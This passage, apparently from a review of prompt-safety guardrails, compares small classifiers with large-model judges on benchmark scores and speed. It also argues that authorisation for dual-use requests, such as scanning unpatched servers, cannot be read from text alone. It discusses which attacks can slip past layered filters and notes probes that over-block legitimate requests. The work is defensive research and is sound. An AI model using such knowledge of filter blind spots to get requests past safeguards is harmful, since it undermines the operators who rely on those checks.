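| Rewarded for labels and intents | 0.958 | 0.743 | 0.836 |
| Nemotron Safety 4B | 0.851 | 0.733 | 0.809 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.860 | 0.667 | 0.782 |
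| GPT-5.4 | 0.920 | 0.676 | 0.815 |

Both rewarded models had to state an intent, so the 0.018 difference between their averages comes from rewarding accurate intents. This gain is modest, and most of the improvement over the untrained model came from the labels and the format. The extra reward helped most on XSTest and ToxicChat, where alarming words often appear in harmless requests.

### Classifiers compared with model judges

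The best small classifier in that table beat GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which act as model judges, on average. The comparison somewhat favours the classifier, because Ferrao and colleagues tried several prompts for the open models but only one for GPT-5.4 and Claude, and newer general models have since replaced both. Still, it shows that a small model trained on about a thousand well-chosen examples can match a much larger one at this task. In *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety*, Islam and Surdeanu (2026) similarly report that their small classifier equals or beats larger ones on three datasets. It also marks the words that explain each decision.

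The small classifiers are fast, too. Ferrao and colleagues' simplest one took 4.7 milliseconds per prompt, and their best took 25.3 because it writes out its reasoning. These times can't be compared with Reflex-Guard's because the two teams must have measured speed differently. Under the same conditions, a model with eight billion parameters could not run faster than an encoder with 33 million.

A judge has advantages that these scores don't measure. Its operator can change the policy by editing a prompt, whereas a fitted classifier needs new labels and a new threshold. It also doesn't depend on a particular contrast between training collections, which misled Schwarz's probes. None of these studies compares classifiers and judges on closely matched pairs at the same low false-positive rate, the comparison operators most need. Until someone does, it is reasonable to have a probe or small classifier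 examine every request and send the ones it flags to a judge, although this won't catch attacks that the first stage misses.

### When authorisation lies outside the text

Some errors would remain even with perfect classifiers and judges. Schwarz writes the correct decision as

H = h(T, I, C)

where T is the text of the request, I is the user's actual intent, and C is the context, including the user's role and whether the owner of the target has given permission. A classifier receives only T. The intents in Ferrao and colleagues' data are also inferences from T, since the people who wrote them saw nothing but the prompt. About 30% of the errors that their simplest classifier made survived all three of the improved versions they checked, and dual-use requests were among them.

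A request for a script that finds unpatched servers on a given network is routine if the user runs the network and the start of a break-in otherwise. No amount of training data can enable a classifier to distinguish these cases, because the data can't show who owns the servers.

Schwarz suggests that services use authenticated evidence of role, ownership and permission for such decisions, along with rate limits and human review. Services shouldn't turn these controls off when a score is low, or let a high score alone override trusted evidence. Even the two probes that blocked 69 of 70 legitimate requests could then be useful, because their scores would only trigger a check. An automatic check of the account's verified permissions would be little burden even if nearly every security analyst triggered it, but human review would delay almost everyone who does legitimate work on these topics.
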